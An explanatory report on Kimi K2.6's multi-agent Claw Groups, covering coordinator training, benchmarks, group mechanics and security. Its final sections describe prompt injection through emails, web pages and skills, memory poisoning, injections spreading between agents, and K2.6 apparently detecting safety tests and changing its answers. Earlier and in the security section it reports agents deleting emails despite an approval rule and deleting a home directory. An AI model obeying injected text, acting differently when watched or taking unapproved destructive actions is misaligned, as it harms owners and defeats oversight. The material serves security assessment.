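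| Memory | Starts with only its instructions and its job | The agent's own lasting memory |
| People | One user sets the task | Several people can take part |

Existing agents can do things that a new sub-agent can't. An agent on an office laptop may have the company's files, access to a calendar and months of notes on how its owner likes reports. But the coordinator knows less about these agents than about the sub-agents in a swarm, whose instructions it writes itself. In a group, it has to rely on a profile of each agent's skills, which may be out of date or may overstate what the agent can do.

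### How Moonshot trained a model to coordinate

Moonshot described its training method in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on K2.6's predecessor. It is a kind of reinforcement learning in which only the coordinator learns from the score for each attempt at a task. The sub-agents run on earlier versions of the model whose weights are frozen.

Freezing the sub-agents makes it easier to work out what the coordinator did well or badly. Suppose it sends five sub-agents to look up facts and the final answer is wrong. One may have misread a page while the other four did good work, or the coordinator may have asked the wrong question. Training all six on one score would penalise the good work too. Frozen sub-agents are more like a search engine of fixed quality, which the coordinator learns to use. Moonshot started with small sub-agents to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

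The score for each attempt has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the coordinator for creating sub-agents. Without it, the model tends to settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But a model can earn this reward by starting dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards the share of sub-tasks that sub-agents complete. The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that in the end only r_perf counts.

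To see why the weights have to shrink, suppose both start at 0.2, and r_parallel is 1 if the coordinator creates sub-agents and 0 if it doesn't.

| Attempt | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Score early in training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Creates ten pointless sub-agents | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Splits the task sensibly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

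Early in training, even the pointless sub-agents score better than working alone, which encourages the model to experiment. By the end they score worst.

Moonshot also chose tasks that would be hard for one agent to finish within its limits, such as searching many sources, reading long documents or downloading many files. The prompts didn't include instructions to work in parallel, so the model had to learn when splitting a task would help.

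### Measuring parallel running time

Counting every step would make a swarm look slow, because sub-agents work at the same time. Moonshot instead counts critical steps, the steps that determine how long the whole job takes:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾)

The job runs in stages, numbered t. For each stage, the formula adds the coordinator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent, then sums these totals across all stages.

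Suppose the coordinator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 20 and 30 steps, and then one step to combine their results. The job takes 62 steps in total but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps. If the coordinator splits the 30-step task between two sub-agents with 15 steps each, the total stays at 62 and the critical steps fall to 22. If it then adds a sub-agent that spends 20 steps repeating another's work, the critical steps stay at 22 but the total rises to 82.

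Moonshot limited attempts by critical steps, so the coordinator could do more within the limit by dividing work evenly. The extra sub-agent in the example would bring no benefit under this measure, but it wouldn't count toward the limit either, even though its owner would pay for almost a third more steps.

The measure also assumes that every step takes the same amount of time. That is reasonable for sub-agents that share a model and a data centre, but less so for a Claw Group, where one agent may run on an old phone and another on a laptop that its owner has just closed. A coordinator trained this way may not have learned to plan for slow or unavailable agents.

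### What the training achieved

Moonshot's most impressive figure comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% as a swarm. However, the single agent failed any question where its record outgrew the context window. When Moonshot let it discard the record and carry on, it scored 74.9%, which reduced the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. On the same basis, K2.6 scored 83.2% alone and 86.3% as a swarm, a lead of 3.1 points.

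The gain in speed is larger. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts into a table, K2.5's swarm reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The swarm also raised the best score from 72.7% to 79.0%.

Outside researchers have been less impressed with K2.5 as a coordinator. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten models on 400 problems of eight types. The coordinator couldn't use tools and had to create sub-agents, choosing a model for each from a fixed pool based on short descriptions. This setup is a little closer to a Claw Group because the workers ran on models with different strengths. K2.5 averaged 32.8 and came ninth, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5.

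K2.5 did better on some tasks that depended on delegation. It came second at tracing the cause of a system failure and at a treasure hunt that needed two kinds of sub-agent, although every model scored 10.3 or less on both. It scored only 12.1 at collecting web results into a table, compared with GPT-5.4's 38.7. In coordination, the models were generally weakest at combining the sub-agents' results.

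K2.5 also ran the most sub-agents at once, on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. A reward for creating sub-agents could lead a model to run so many, although Moonshot phased the reward out, and Gao and colleagues did not test the cause.

K2.5's low scores might also be due to the workers. Moonshot trained K2.5 to direct versions of itself, but in this study it directed small models, most of them from other companies. That would matter for Claw Groups, where members can add agents that run on any model. The ban on using tools may also have lowered its scores, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

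None of this shows how well K2.6 coordinates. Its training is undisclosed and may not have included other companies' agents or Claw Groups. Zhang's (2026) survey of research on training teams of agents, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained coordinator. It treats the limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps as company figures that nobody has reproduced.

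### One task from goal to delivery

A Kimi help page suggests asking a group for a four-day travel guide to Sanya, a beach resort in southern China, with hotels, restaurants, a daily itinerary and an interactive map. The table shows how a group with three agents would handle that request. The steps come from Moonshot, but the details of the example are invented.

| Step | In the example | Where Moonshot describes it |
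|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | The user names the group, writes its goal and adds three agents | Help pages |
| Split the task | The coordinator opens threads for places to stay and eat, the itinerary and the map | Help pages |
| Match tasks to agents | It gives the map to an agent that can build web pages | Help pages, but the criteria only in the launch post |
| Work in threads | Each agent works from the history of its own thread | Help pages |
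| Deal with a stalled agent | The hotel agent goes silent, so the coordinator gives its task to another | Launch post only |
| Check the result | The coordinator compares the map with the itinerary | Launch post only |
| Deliver | The finished guide appears in the main chat and the other files in the workspace | Help pages |

After the user enters a goal, which is required, and selects the agents, Kimi automatically assigns a coordinator called "Kimi Conductor". According to the help pages, the coordinator gives each thread to suitable agents. It chooses them based on their skill profiles and available tools, according to the launch post.

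Threads keep each agent's working material out of the main chat. The hotel agent might read sixty reviews that the map agent doesn't need. Without threads, those reviews would take up space in the map agent's context window. The user can open a thread to see how the work is going.

The separation can also keep agents from seeing information they need. If the hotel agent rejects a hotel because of building work next door, the itinerary agent won't know unless someone passes this on. Moonshot AI says on its product page that the coordinator manages dependencies, which could mean holding back the itinerary until the hotel is settled. It says in its launch post that agents can share intermediate results, but it hasn't explained how a result gets from one thread to another. Chen and colleagues attributed K2.6's lower pass rate in the multi-agent framework EDICT to details lost in handovers.

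Moonshot claims in its launch post that the coordinator detects when an agent fails or stalls, then reassigns the task or creates new sub-tasks, but it doesn't specify how long an agent must be silent to count as stalled. That limit is hard to choose. With a short limit, the coordinator will sometimes replace an agent that is merely slow, while a long one leaves the group waiting for an agent on a disconnected laptop.

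Replacing a slow agent that was reading hotel reviews does little harm. But if the agent had reserved a room and lost its connection before reporting back, its replacement could reserve a second one. To reassign the job safely, the coordinator would have to find out what the first agent had already done, which may be impossible while that agent is offline.

The user still has to handle at least some stalls. If an agent doesn't answer in the group, Kimi's *Claw Group Chat overview* advises the user to check in a private chat whether the agent is connected. If it is, the user can ask Kimi to diagnose the group session. These instructions don't mention automatic reassignment.

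Moonshot has published even less about how the coordinator checks the agents' work. The launch post says only that it manages deliverables "from initiation through validation to completion." A coordinator could check a finished map against the itinerary without help, but to confirm the hotel prices, it would need an agent to look them up again. If it only reads the first agent's summary, it will probably miss any mistake the agent stated confidently.

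### Who receives a message

Users write in the main chat much as they would in a group on a messaging app. They can address an agent by putting @ before its name.

| Message | What happens |
|---|---|
| No mention | The coordinator decides whether to respond, and may deal with the message silently |
| One agent | Only that agent receives it |
| Several agents | All of them receive it, and the coordinator manages their work |
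| @Kimi | The coordinator treats it as a request to plan or assign work |

The effect of a message is hardest to predict when it has no mention. If a user writes "we'd prefer somewhere quiet" and sees no response, the coordinator may have updated the hotel search or decided that the remark needed no action. Mentioning Kimi is safer when a change must take effect.

Writing to one agent is quick, but the other agents don't get the message. If the user tells the map agent to remove a beach, the itinerary may still include it. The help pages don't explain whether such a change later reaches the coordinator.

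Agents can also keep answering each other after there is nothing left to do. The help pages say to type /stop when this happens. This seems to be a weakness across the field. Zhang lists five decisions that a coordinator has to learn, including when to create an agent and when to stop, and found no published method in the survey's collection that explicitly trained the stopping decision.

### Group rules

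Group rules are standing instructions that the coordinator and every agent read before starting a task. The user adds a rule by telling Kimi what to add rather than by editing a settings file. For example, the user can tell Kimi that every analysis must include its data sources or that all reports should be in Chinese. Kimi then updates the rules and notifies the group. Rules can also ban certain topics, reserve a type of task for one agent, or require checks before delivery.

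Agents reread the rules for each task, so a rule should still apply after the chat is summarized, when an instruction given only in the chat can be lost. The user also doesn't have to repeat a preference to each agent.

Group rules are only prompts, so agents may break them, and a larger group makes it more likely that at least one agent will. If each of five agents follows a rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five will follow it about 90% of the time. In the Sanya example, a rule requiring a source for every price would help the coordinator spot missing sources, but a price with a source could still be wrong.

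### Several agents or several roles

Kimi also recommends groups for getting a range of opinions, arguing that a single AI won't challenge itself but several agents will challenge each other. In one suggested task, a user who can't decide whether to take on a freelance project asks different agents to consider the money, the time and the career effects.

Having agents argue different sides could raise points that a single answer would leave out. But if all the agents run on K2.6, they have the same training and may share a wrong assumption, even in different roles. Agents that run on different models would probably be more independent. A user could also get some of the benefit by asking one model to argue each side in turn, and Moonshot has not published a comparison of that approach with a group.

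The case for using a group is stronger when its agents have access to different things. Another suggested task runs every day at 9:00. One agent checks the weather and the calendar, a second recommends an outfit, and a third reads out the day's three priorities through a speaker. The agents may be on different devices, so one agent alone might not be able to do all of this.

### Moonshot's marketing team

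Moonshot's only account of real work in Claw Groups is about its own marketing. According to the launch post, the company uses groups to produce content and run launch campaigns from start to finish. The team includes agents that make demos, benchmarks, videos and social media posts. K2.6 coordinates the agents, which share intermediate results.

This is a sensible use because a benchmark chart can go into both a video and a post, which gives the agents a reason to pass work to each other, and a person can review everything before it goes out. But Moonshot gives no figures for how many agents took part, how often the coordinator reassigned a task, or how much of the output people had to rewrite. It also describes the agents as "K2.6-powered", so the example doesn't show how well the coordinator works with agents on other models.

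Moonshot hasn't published any test scores for Claw Groups. The K2.6 swarm scores in the launch post come from sub-agents that the coordinator created itself. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a trial of Claw Groups either. A useful trial would give the same jobs to a group and to its best single agent. It would also disconnect a worker halfway through and record whether the group recovered, how long that took and whether it repeated any work.

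### The feature since April

Claw Groups still seems to be a preview. In August 2026, Moonshot's product page had the heading "Claw Groups (Preview)", and the help centre instructions had barely changed since May. Kimi's App Store listing for the K2.6 release invited users to bring their agents and friends into a group chat, so ordinary users could try the feature soon after the model came out.

There has been no sign since then of a full release or a withdrawal. In November, Kimi's help centre still had a section on Kimi Claw, the service that includes the group chats. Moonshot's release notes for Kimi Work, its desktop app, mention Agent Swarm and sub-agents between July and 12 November but never Claw Groups. This is weak evidence of neglect, because Kimi Work is a separate product, but it suggests that Moonshot has put more of its recent effort elsewhere.

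The coordinator in a newly created group may no longer run on K2.6, the model named in the launch post. The help pages refer only to "Kimi Conductor", which Moonshot could move to a newer model without rewriting the pages, and K2.6 is due to leave Moonshot's API by the end of December.

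## How agents on different devices join and talk

Moonshot AI offers four ways to connect an agent to Kimi so that it can join a group, and all of them use OpenClaw.

| Kind of agent | Where it runs | How the owner connects it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Kimi Claw | A server that Moonshot manages | Clicks a button and waits a few minutes |
| Desktop Kimi Claw | The owner's Mac or Windows computer | Installs Kimi's desktop app and deploys the agent from there |
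| Android Claw | An Android phone, such as an old one lying idle | Chooses the Android option in Kimi |
| Linked OpenClaw | A Mac, Windows, Linux or Android device | Installs Kimi's plugin next to the existing agent |

Kimi allows one desktop agent per account. A subscriber who installs it on a second computer has to disconnect the first, so someone who wants agents at home and at the office needs to link an ordinary OpenClaw on one of the machines. The desktop app can also copy the persona, memory, chat history and files of an OpenClaw agent already on the computer. The copy is a second agent, and presumably later activity in one doesn't carry over to the other.

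After the owner of an existing OpenClaw agent installs the plugin, the agent appears in Kimi's list of workers that the owner can add to a group.

Other people join through an invitation link or QR code from the group's owner. They can join the chat alone or bring an agent, which becomes a worker. This lets a colleague's office computer take part even if the group's owner has no account on it, though admitting someone else's agent carries security risks.

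### Any device, any model

In its launch post, Moonshot AI claimed that users could add agents "from any device, running any model". The claim about models is plausible because the help pages don't restrict which model a linked agent uses. One worker could run on Claude and another on a small local model. Moonshot AI also lets subscribers switch its hosted agents to K3.

The supported systems cover most computers but not iPhones or iPads, so "any device" is an exaggeration. An iPhone owner can chat in a group through the Kimi app, but the agent has to run somewhere else.

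The framework is a bigger restriction. As of mid-August 2026, the help pages offered no way to add a Hermes agent to a Claw Group, although the launch post praises K2.6's performance in Hermes Agent shortly before it introduces Claw Groups. Moonshot's guide explains how to use Kimi models in Hermes Agent through Moonshot's API. It lists the command line, Telegram, Discord, Slack and WhatsApp as places to talk to the agent, but not Kimi's group chats.

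A user could in principle get around this by having an OpenClaw worker on the same computer run Hermes Agent from the command line and post its answer in the group. But the coordinator would detect only the OpenClaw agent and might have no information about what Hermes Agent could do.

Hermes Agent also has its own group chats. Nous Research describes a "Bot Mode" that turns a user's Hermes profiles into named bots, each with its own model, memory and skills. An update on 1 September made these groups smoother to use, according to *Hermes新版本上线群聊模式，网友：它要干掉马斯克的Grok Bot了* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Users can call on a single bot with an @ and interrupt a task while it runs. For someone whose agents all run on Hermes Agent, these groups may be a better choice than a Claw Group.

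### The version limit

Kimi also requires a linked OpenClaw to be a version from 2026.03.13 to 2026.4.5, although another Kimi help page excludes 2026.03.13. OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, so the range covers about three weeks of releases. The limits were the same in Kimi's May and mid-August instructions.

When Moonshot announced Claw Groups, the upper limit on OpenClaw versions already excluded that day's release, 2026.4.20. Moonshot's guide to using K3 in OpenClaw is written for version 2026.7.1, so anyone who followed it would have an agent too new to join a group.

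Moonshot doesn't explain the upper limit. The plugin may depend on parts of OpenClaw that changed after early April. ClawHub's *Worker Safety*, a set of instructions for agents in Kimi's service, warns that plugins are tightly coupled to the OpenClaw version. Alternatively, newer versions may work and Moonshot may not have updated the page. If the limit is real, owners have to keep OpenClaw at a release from early April and miss months of fixes.

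The desktop app probably offers a way around the limit, which applies to OpenClaw "from another platform". An owner could have Kimi install its own version of OpenClaw and copy the old agent's memory and files into it. The owner could then keep the original up to date outside the group.

### What a worker does when a message arrives

The most detailed public instructions for a worker are in *Kimiim*, a skill by forest (@yurken) on ClawHub, the library where OpenClaw users share skills. The listing shows no connection to Moonshot. The skill has the same coordinator, threads and group rules as Moonshot's help pages, so its author evidently knew the product well. But the help pages don't mention the skill, and workers in a real group may follow different instructions.

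The skill uses a command-line program, kimiim-cli, to read and post in the group. When a message arrives, the worker gathers information in four steps before it starts the task:

1. It fetches the group's details and rules, which also reveal whether the message came from the main chat or a thread.
2. It reads its notes from earlier work in the group.
3. It lists the members, along with the short ID it needs to mention each one.
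4. It reads the recent messages, 20 by default.

The worker then does the job and replies in one or two plain sentences, with any files attached. If new messages change the task while it is working, it reads them before continuing.

These steps matter because group messages often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the coordinator tells the map agent from the Sanya example to "use the second hotel instead". The recent messages should show which hotel that is, but if the list is 30 messages back, the agent has to request older messages or it may pick the wrong hotel.

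The worker also has to reply using the thread's ID, which is different from the group's. If it uses the group's ID by mistake, it will post its working notes in the main chat.

### Group memory

The worker keeps its notes in a memory.md file, in a folder named after the group. This file is separate from the agent's long-term memory, so details of the Sanya trip should stay out of its owner's other conversations. The worker uses this one file for the main chat and all the threads, and labels each note from a thread with the thread's ID and topic.

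Despite the name, agents don't seem to share group memory. The folder is in each agent's own OpenClaw workspace, so three workers would have three files, and the skill has no step for synchronising them. If the restaurant agent records that the user is vegetarian, the itinerary agent won't have that information unless someone also posts it in the chat. A requirement that every agent needs is safer in the group rules, which they all fetch from the same place.

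Naming the folder after the group could also cause trouble, because the group's owner can change the name at any time. After a change, an agent that followed the skill literally would look for a folder with the new name and find no notes, although the old file would still be on the disk.

### How the skill limits talk between workers

According to forest, agents receive a message only if it mentions them. When one worker mentions another, the second takes a turn, and if its reply mentions the first, the first takes another turn. Two agents could therefore keep replying to each other indefinitely, even if they are only exchanging thanks.

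This would cost more than one might expect from such short messages. A worker that follows the skill makes at least five tool calls per message, four to read and one to reply, so an exchange of 40 messages takes at least 200 calls. If each call sends a 20,000-token record back to the model, the exchange uses four million input tokens. That is $3.80 at K2.6's launch price without caching, or $0.64 if every token comes from the cache.

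The skill therefore lets a worker start a conversation with another worker only when the coordinator has just mentioned both of them in the same message. The worker may then mention one other worker and ask one question. That worker replies once, and the first worker posts a conclusion or returns the job to the coordinator. Neither may bring in a third agent.

For example, the coordinator might ask the hotel and itinerary agents to decide whether a beach hotel is too far from the centre. The itinerary agent asks for the distance, the hotel agent replies "14 kilometres", and the itinerary agent concludes that staying there would add an hour of travel each day. Without the limits, the hotel agent might ask the map agent about traffic, and the map agent might ask which day the user meant.

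To end a discussion, a worker starts its message with one of four Chinese labels, which mark a conclusion, an open question, a blocked task or a return to the coordinator. The message must not mention any agent, so it shouldn't prompt another reply. This works well for a conclusion, but a blocked worker needs help and can't mention the coordinator, so it has to rely on the coordinator noticing an unaddressed message. The coordinator considers unaddressed messages from users, but Moonshot doesn't specify whether it also considers those from workers.

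Some of the skill's advice also conflicts. It encourages agents to be active, express real opinions and respond directly to useful ideas, but they must also stay silent unless the coordinator has introduced them. A less capable model may balance these poorly, and nothing in the skill enforces the limits if it does.

If agents get stuck in a loop, the fallback is for a user to send /stop to the main chat. Someone has to notice the loop first, which may take hours if it starts overnight. Kimi doesn't explain what happens to a running tool call, so a user who stops a group in the middle of a job should check what the agents have already changed.

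### A morning briefing on three devices

The daily 9:00 routine is the clearest cross-device example in Kimi's help pages. Suppose an agent on an Android phone reads the weather and the calendar, a cloud Kimi Claw suggests clothes, and an agent on a kitchen laptop announces the three priorities. The table uses invented details to show how this might work under forest's rules.

| Agent | What the coordinator sends it | What it sends back |
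|---|---|---|
| Phone | A request for today's weather and calendar | 6°C, rain from 15:00, client meeting at 10:00, tax form due, outdoor dinner at 19:00 |
| Cloud | The weather and the calendar entries | Suit, waterproof coat and warm shoes |
| Laptop | The calendar entries | Confirmation that it has announced the meeting, the tax form and the dinner |

The phone agent has to go first because the other two need its results. The cloud and laptop agents can then work at the same time.

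Sending results through the coordinator takes more messages than passing them directly from one worker to the next. But the skill forbids such chains, and the coordinator can more easily notice a missing result if every result comes back to it.

The agents exchange only messages and files. The cloud agent never opens the calendar, so its only information about the dinner is what the phone agent sent. If the phone agent had left out the word "outdoor", the cloud agent might have suggested lighter shoes, and neither agent would have had any sign of a mistake.

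Moonshot doesn't explain what starts the routine at 9:00. The coordinator might keep the schedule, or one of the agents might run a scheduled job in its own OpenClaw. If that job is on the phone and the battery is flat, the routine won't start, and the coordinator may have no record that it was due.

### When one device is offline

If the coordinator does start the routine, the effect of an outage depends on which device is down. Losing the cloud agent matters least, because either of the other agents could suggest clothes.

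If the phone is off, another agent can look up the weather, but the calendar may be available only on the phone. The group could still suggest a coat and tell the user that the calendar was unavailable. Worse, yesterday's calendar entries may still be among the 20 messages each worker reads, and an agent that doesn't check the dates could announce yesterday's meetings as today's.

If the laptop is asleep, no other agent can use the kitchen speaker. The coordinator could post the priorities in the main chat, but a user waiting to hear them would have to think to look there. It is also unclear whether the request waits for the laptop to reconnect. If it does, the agent may announce the morning's priorities at 14:00. A group rule against announcing anything more than half an hour old would help.

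The coordinator may not be able to tell why an agent is silent. Kimi's *No replies or slow responses* lists three common reasons a Kimi Claw may not reply: the agent is offline, its connection to the server has broken, or the server is overloaded. If the connection has broken, the agent may already have made the announcement, so a second request could cause the agent to repeat it.

The owner can check the agent's status in Kimi's settings, where a green dot means online and a red one means offline. The suggested repairs are, in order, to send another message, restart the Gateway, repair the configuration and, as a last resort, restore the initial settings. Restoring them keeps the agent's workspace files, long-term memory and scheduled tasks, so its group notes should remain, but the owner has to reconnect chat apps such as WeChat.

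## Security, permissions and human control

An agent that reads its owner's calendar every morning could also send that calendar to a stranger. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent's mistakes are harder to contain because its outputs are actions with side effects, as *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

An always-on agent has access to its owner's accounts, reads text from strangers, keeps notes between sessions and works unsupervised. Each of these makes the others more dangerous. If a scam email arrives at 2 a.m., the agent may read it at the next heartbeat, save a false claim from it in memory and later pay a fake invoice before its owner has seen the email.

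### Harm without an attacker

Some of the damage so far has been accidental. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue said the agent had lost this instruction when it summarised its conversation history, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which examines nine agent incidents. In another of the nine, a sub-agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder path wrong and deleted the user's home directory.

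Agents don't seem to be much more careful when the stakes are higher. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) measured how often coding agents went ahead with incomplete server-administration instructions. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would do limited damage, and in 64.0% when the damage could be broad or irreversible. The rate fell more, from 72.3% to 58.5%, as the instructions gave less indication of what the user wanted. An owner therefore can't count on the agent to recognise a dangerous command, and needs software that forces the agent to stop.

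### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into text the model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its owner. In the indirect form, the attacker places the instructions in something the agent reads during its normal work, such as an email, a web page or a code comment, and never contacts the agent directly. This is possible because the owner's request and the attacker's instructions both reach the model as text, and the model doesn't reliably tell them apart.

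A successful prompt injection may make a chatbot give an inappropriate answer, but it may make an agent with a mailbox and a command line delete files or send them to someone else. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, therefore treats injection as a question of what the agent has authority to do. It reports few successful attacks on systems without outside tools. OpenClaw, at the other extreme, takes in text from many chat apps and websites and has direct access to files and logged-in accounts.

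An injection can also persist after the conversation ends. In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of OpenClaw with four models, agents accepted between 87.5% and 100% of attempts to plant false information in their memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) is about versions of this attack in which the agent keeps the false information without telling its user.

Background runs make this harder to notice. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines this problem. In April, OpenClaw's heartbeats normally ran in the agent's main session, so text the agent read during a 3:00 heartbeat could still be in the conversation when the owner wrote at 9:00, even if the agent had answered HEARTBEAT_OK and the owner had seen nothing.

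Attackers can also reach an agent through skills in public libraries. Agents treat a skill's text as instructions to follow, so an attacker who writes a skill doesn't need to disguise the instructions as something else. Installing the skill always puts the attacker's text in the agent's workspace. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) cites a large empirical study of malicious skills already in circulation.

### Tests of OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5

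Several research groups have attacked OpenClaw agents running on K2.5. Their results are only indirect evidence about K2.6, because its additional training could have made it better or worse at resisting attacks.

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a realistic workplace, such as a law office or a software company. After about 45 turns of ordinary work, the agent encountered a harmful instruction in a skill, an email or a web page. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully carried out the harmful action. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) used a live server with test email and chat accounts, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance.

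Two other studies focused on dangerous commands. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) covers 205 test cases run on plain OpenClaw and products built from it, including Kimi Claw. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin et al., 2026) covers 47 attack scenarios run on six models.

| Test | Attacks | Success with K2.5 | Success across the models in OpenClaw |
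|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 120 | 60.8% | 40.0% to 75.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 169 | Within the range for all models | 10.7% to 29.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 205 | 24% in OpenClaw, 41% in Kimi Claw | 19% with GPT-5.4 mini, 24% with K2.5 |
| Shan and colleagues | 47 | 72% | 17% to 83% |

The rates vary widely between tests because the attacks differ. K2.5 ranked between the safest and least safe models in every test except Wang and colleagues' test of plain OpenClaw, where it did worse than the only other model.

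Wei and colleagues found that K2.5 carried out 77.5% of the attacks placed in skills, 60.0% of those in emails and 45.0% of those on web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest model overall, and the only one that never forwarded login details or took a destructive action. However, it accepted false statements in web text, even though it checked web text that gave it instructions.

The figures from Wang and colleagues look worse than they are in one respect, because they include commands such as listing network connections, which an owner may have good reason to run. It is more worrying that Kimi Claw carried out 8 of 12 attempts to spread from one machine to another, compared with 1 of 12 for plain OpenClaw with the same model. But Kimi Claw blocked all 15 attempts to send data out, while plain OpenClaw allowed three. The framework can therefore greatly change an agent's safety even when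 the model stays the same.

Kimi's website also had a keyword filter that blocked messages naming certain sensitive system files. The filter would stop some crude requests from users, but probably not instructions the agent finds in an email, because those don't pass through the message box.

### Safety evidence for K2.6 itself

In its launch post, Moonshot AI claimed that K2.6 has "enhanced safety awareness during extended research tasks" but gave no figure and named no test. The claim is also limited to research, which is a narrower job than running an inbox or a server.

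The most useful outside evidence is *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh. On fixed public tests of resistance to prompt injection, K2.6 scored 99.81 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100. The testers then had another model, GLM-5.2, invent new attacks and change its approach when one failed. Nine of 15 injection attempts succeeded against K2.6, compared with 3 of 12 against Opus 4.8. Across all five areas of the study, 27 of 64 attempts succeeded against K2.6 and 6 of 60 against Opus 4.8.

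The attacking model chose these small samples itself, so 60% is not a reliable estimate of K2.6's failure rate. The testers also counted an attack as successful even if forbidden content appeared only in the model's reasoning, and they tested K2.6 through Moonshot's API, not inside OpenClaw. Still, real attackers can also try again, and the fixed tests showed almost none of the difference between the two models. Superagent.sh suspects that much of that difference comes from the safety filters around Anthropic's model, but didn't test this.

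K2.6 may also behave differently when it detects a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes an experiment in which Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, put models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. K2.6 detected the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in nearly 80%, so the problem is not limited to Moonshot's models.

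This would complicate any safety score Moonshot might publish, though it doesn't show that K2.6 behaves badly outside tests. The model did resist a well-known three-year-old jailbreak. Clement Neo, co-founder of Neo Research, is quoted in Luma's *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests* warning that developers' own tests might not reflect how a model acts after release.

### What a Claw Group adds

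Group chats were the weakest point in the live tests by Zhao and colleagues. A stranger in a WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack group mentioned the agent and asked for something harmful, such as a cryptocurrency transfer. All 15 of these attacks worked on every model. They made up 15 of the roughly 18 attacks that succeeded against the most resistant model.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test Claw Groups, where Kimi's coordinator might catch some of these requests. But a message that mentions one agent goes only to that agent, so the coordinator may not see it in time.

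When a guest brings an agent into a group, both the group's owner and the guest take on risk. The owner can't inspect the agent's model, memory or skills. The agent has access to the guest's files and accounts, and it starts to receive requests from people the guest may not know.

An attack on one agent can reach others through the material they share. *ClawKeeper* (2026) cites research showing that injected instructions can spread between connected agents. In the Sanya example, the hotel agent might copy a poisoned review into its report, and the itinerary agent might trust the report because it came from another agent in the group. A harmful group rule would spread even faster, since every agent reads the rules before starting a task.

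*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested K2.5 in a similar mix of people and agents. It put OpenClaw agents running on Claude Opus and K2.5 into Discord servers with their owners and, in some cases, other people and agents. The agents had lasting memory and their own email accounts. Wei and colleagues count eleven case studies of failures from the experiment. These describe what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

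Kimi's help page gives the group's owner some control over who takes part, but leaves several practical questions open.

| What the owner can do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| Create an invitation link or QR code, which expires | How long it lasts, and whether the owner approves each person who uses it |
| Remove any member, including another person's agent | Whether the agent keeps its notes and copies of files |
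| Stop regular users from sending messages | Whether this also stops their agents |
| Edit the group's name and goal | Whether other members can change the group rules |
| Let anyone with a link read the chat | Whether readers can also open threads and workspace files |

Most importantly, the help page doesn't describe any setting that limits which files, accounts or tools an agent can use for the group. The agent presumably keeps all its normal access unless its owner restricts it in OpenClaw.

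Public viewing is off by default. Public readers can't post, so they can't send the agents instructions, but they can still learn a lot. For example, if the morning briefing group were public, anyone with the link could see that its owner has a client meeting at 10:00 and will be out for dinner at 19:00.

### Who receives the data

Every call sends the model a record that may include emails, documents and notes from the agent's memory, so the choice of host determines which company receives them.

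| How K2.6 runs | Who receives the model's input | Where the agent keeps its files |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Claw in the cloud | Moonshot | A server that Moonshot manages |
| OpenClaw with Moonshot's API | Moonshot | The owner's machine |
| OpenClaw with another host | That host | The owner's machine |
| OpenClaw with the owner's own model server | No outside model provider | The owner's machine |

Ubicloud lists Moonshot's API as located in China. A company that can't send data there could use a host such as Cloudflare, but it would have to trust that host instead. Running the model privately avoids both problems but requires a powerful server. Moonshot AI's listing on Dell's model site includes four compatible Dell configurations with Nvidia or AMD chips.

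Joining a Claw Group partly undoes this choice. Wang and colleagues describe how Kimi's plugin passes requests from Kimi's website to the owner's OpenClaw and returns the results the same way. The plugin can also upload local files to Kimi. Even an agent that runs on Claude or a private copy of K2.6 would therefore send its group messages and shared files through Moonshot's service.

Private hosting doesn't prevent prompt injection, and a hijacked agent can still email a file to the attacker. Hosting the model privately may also remove a layer of protection. In Ubicloud's study, Moonshot's service blocked three prompts before they reached K2.6. A private server would have no such filter unless its owner added one.

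The British and US government institutes that evaluate advanced AI have tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model. According to TechInformed, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't prevent these attempts.

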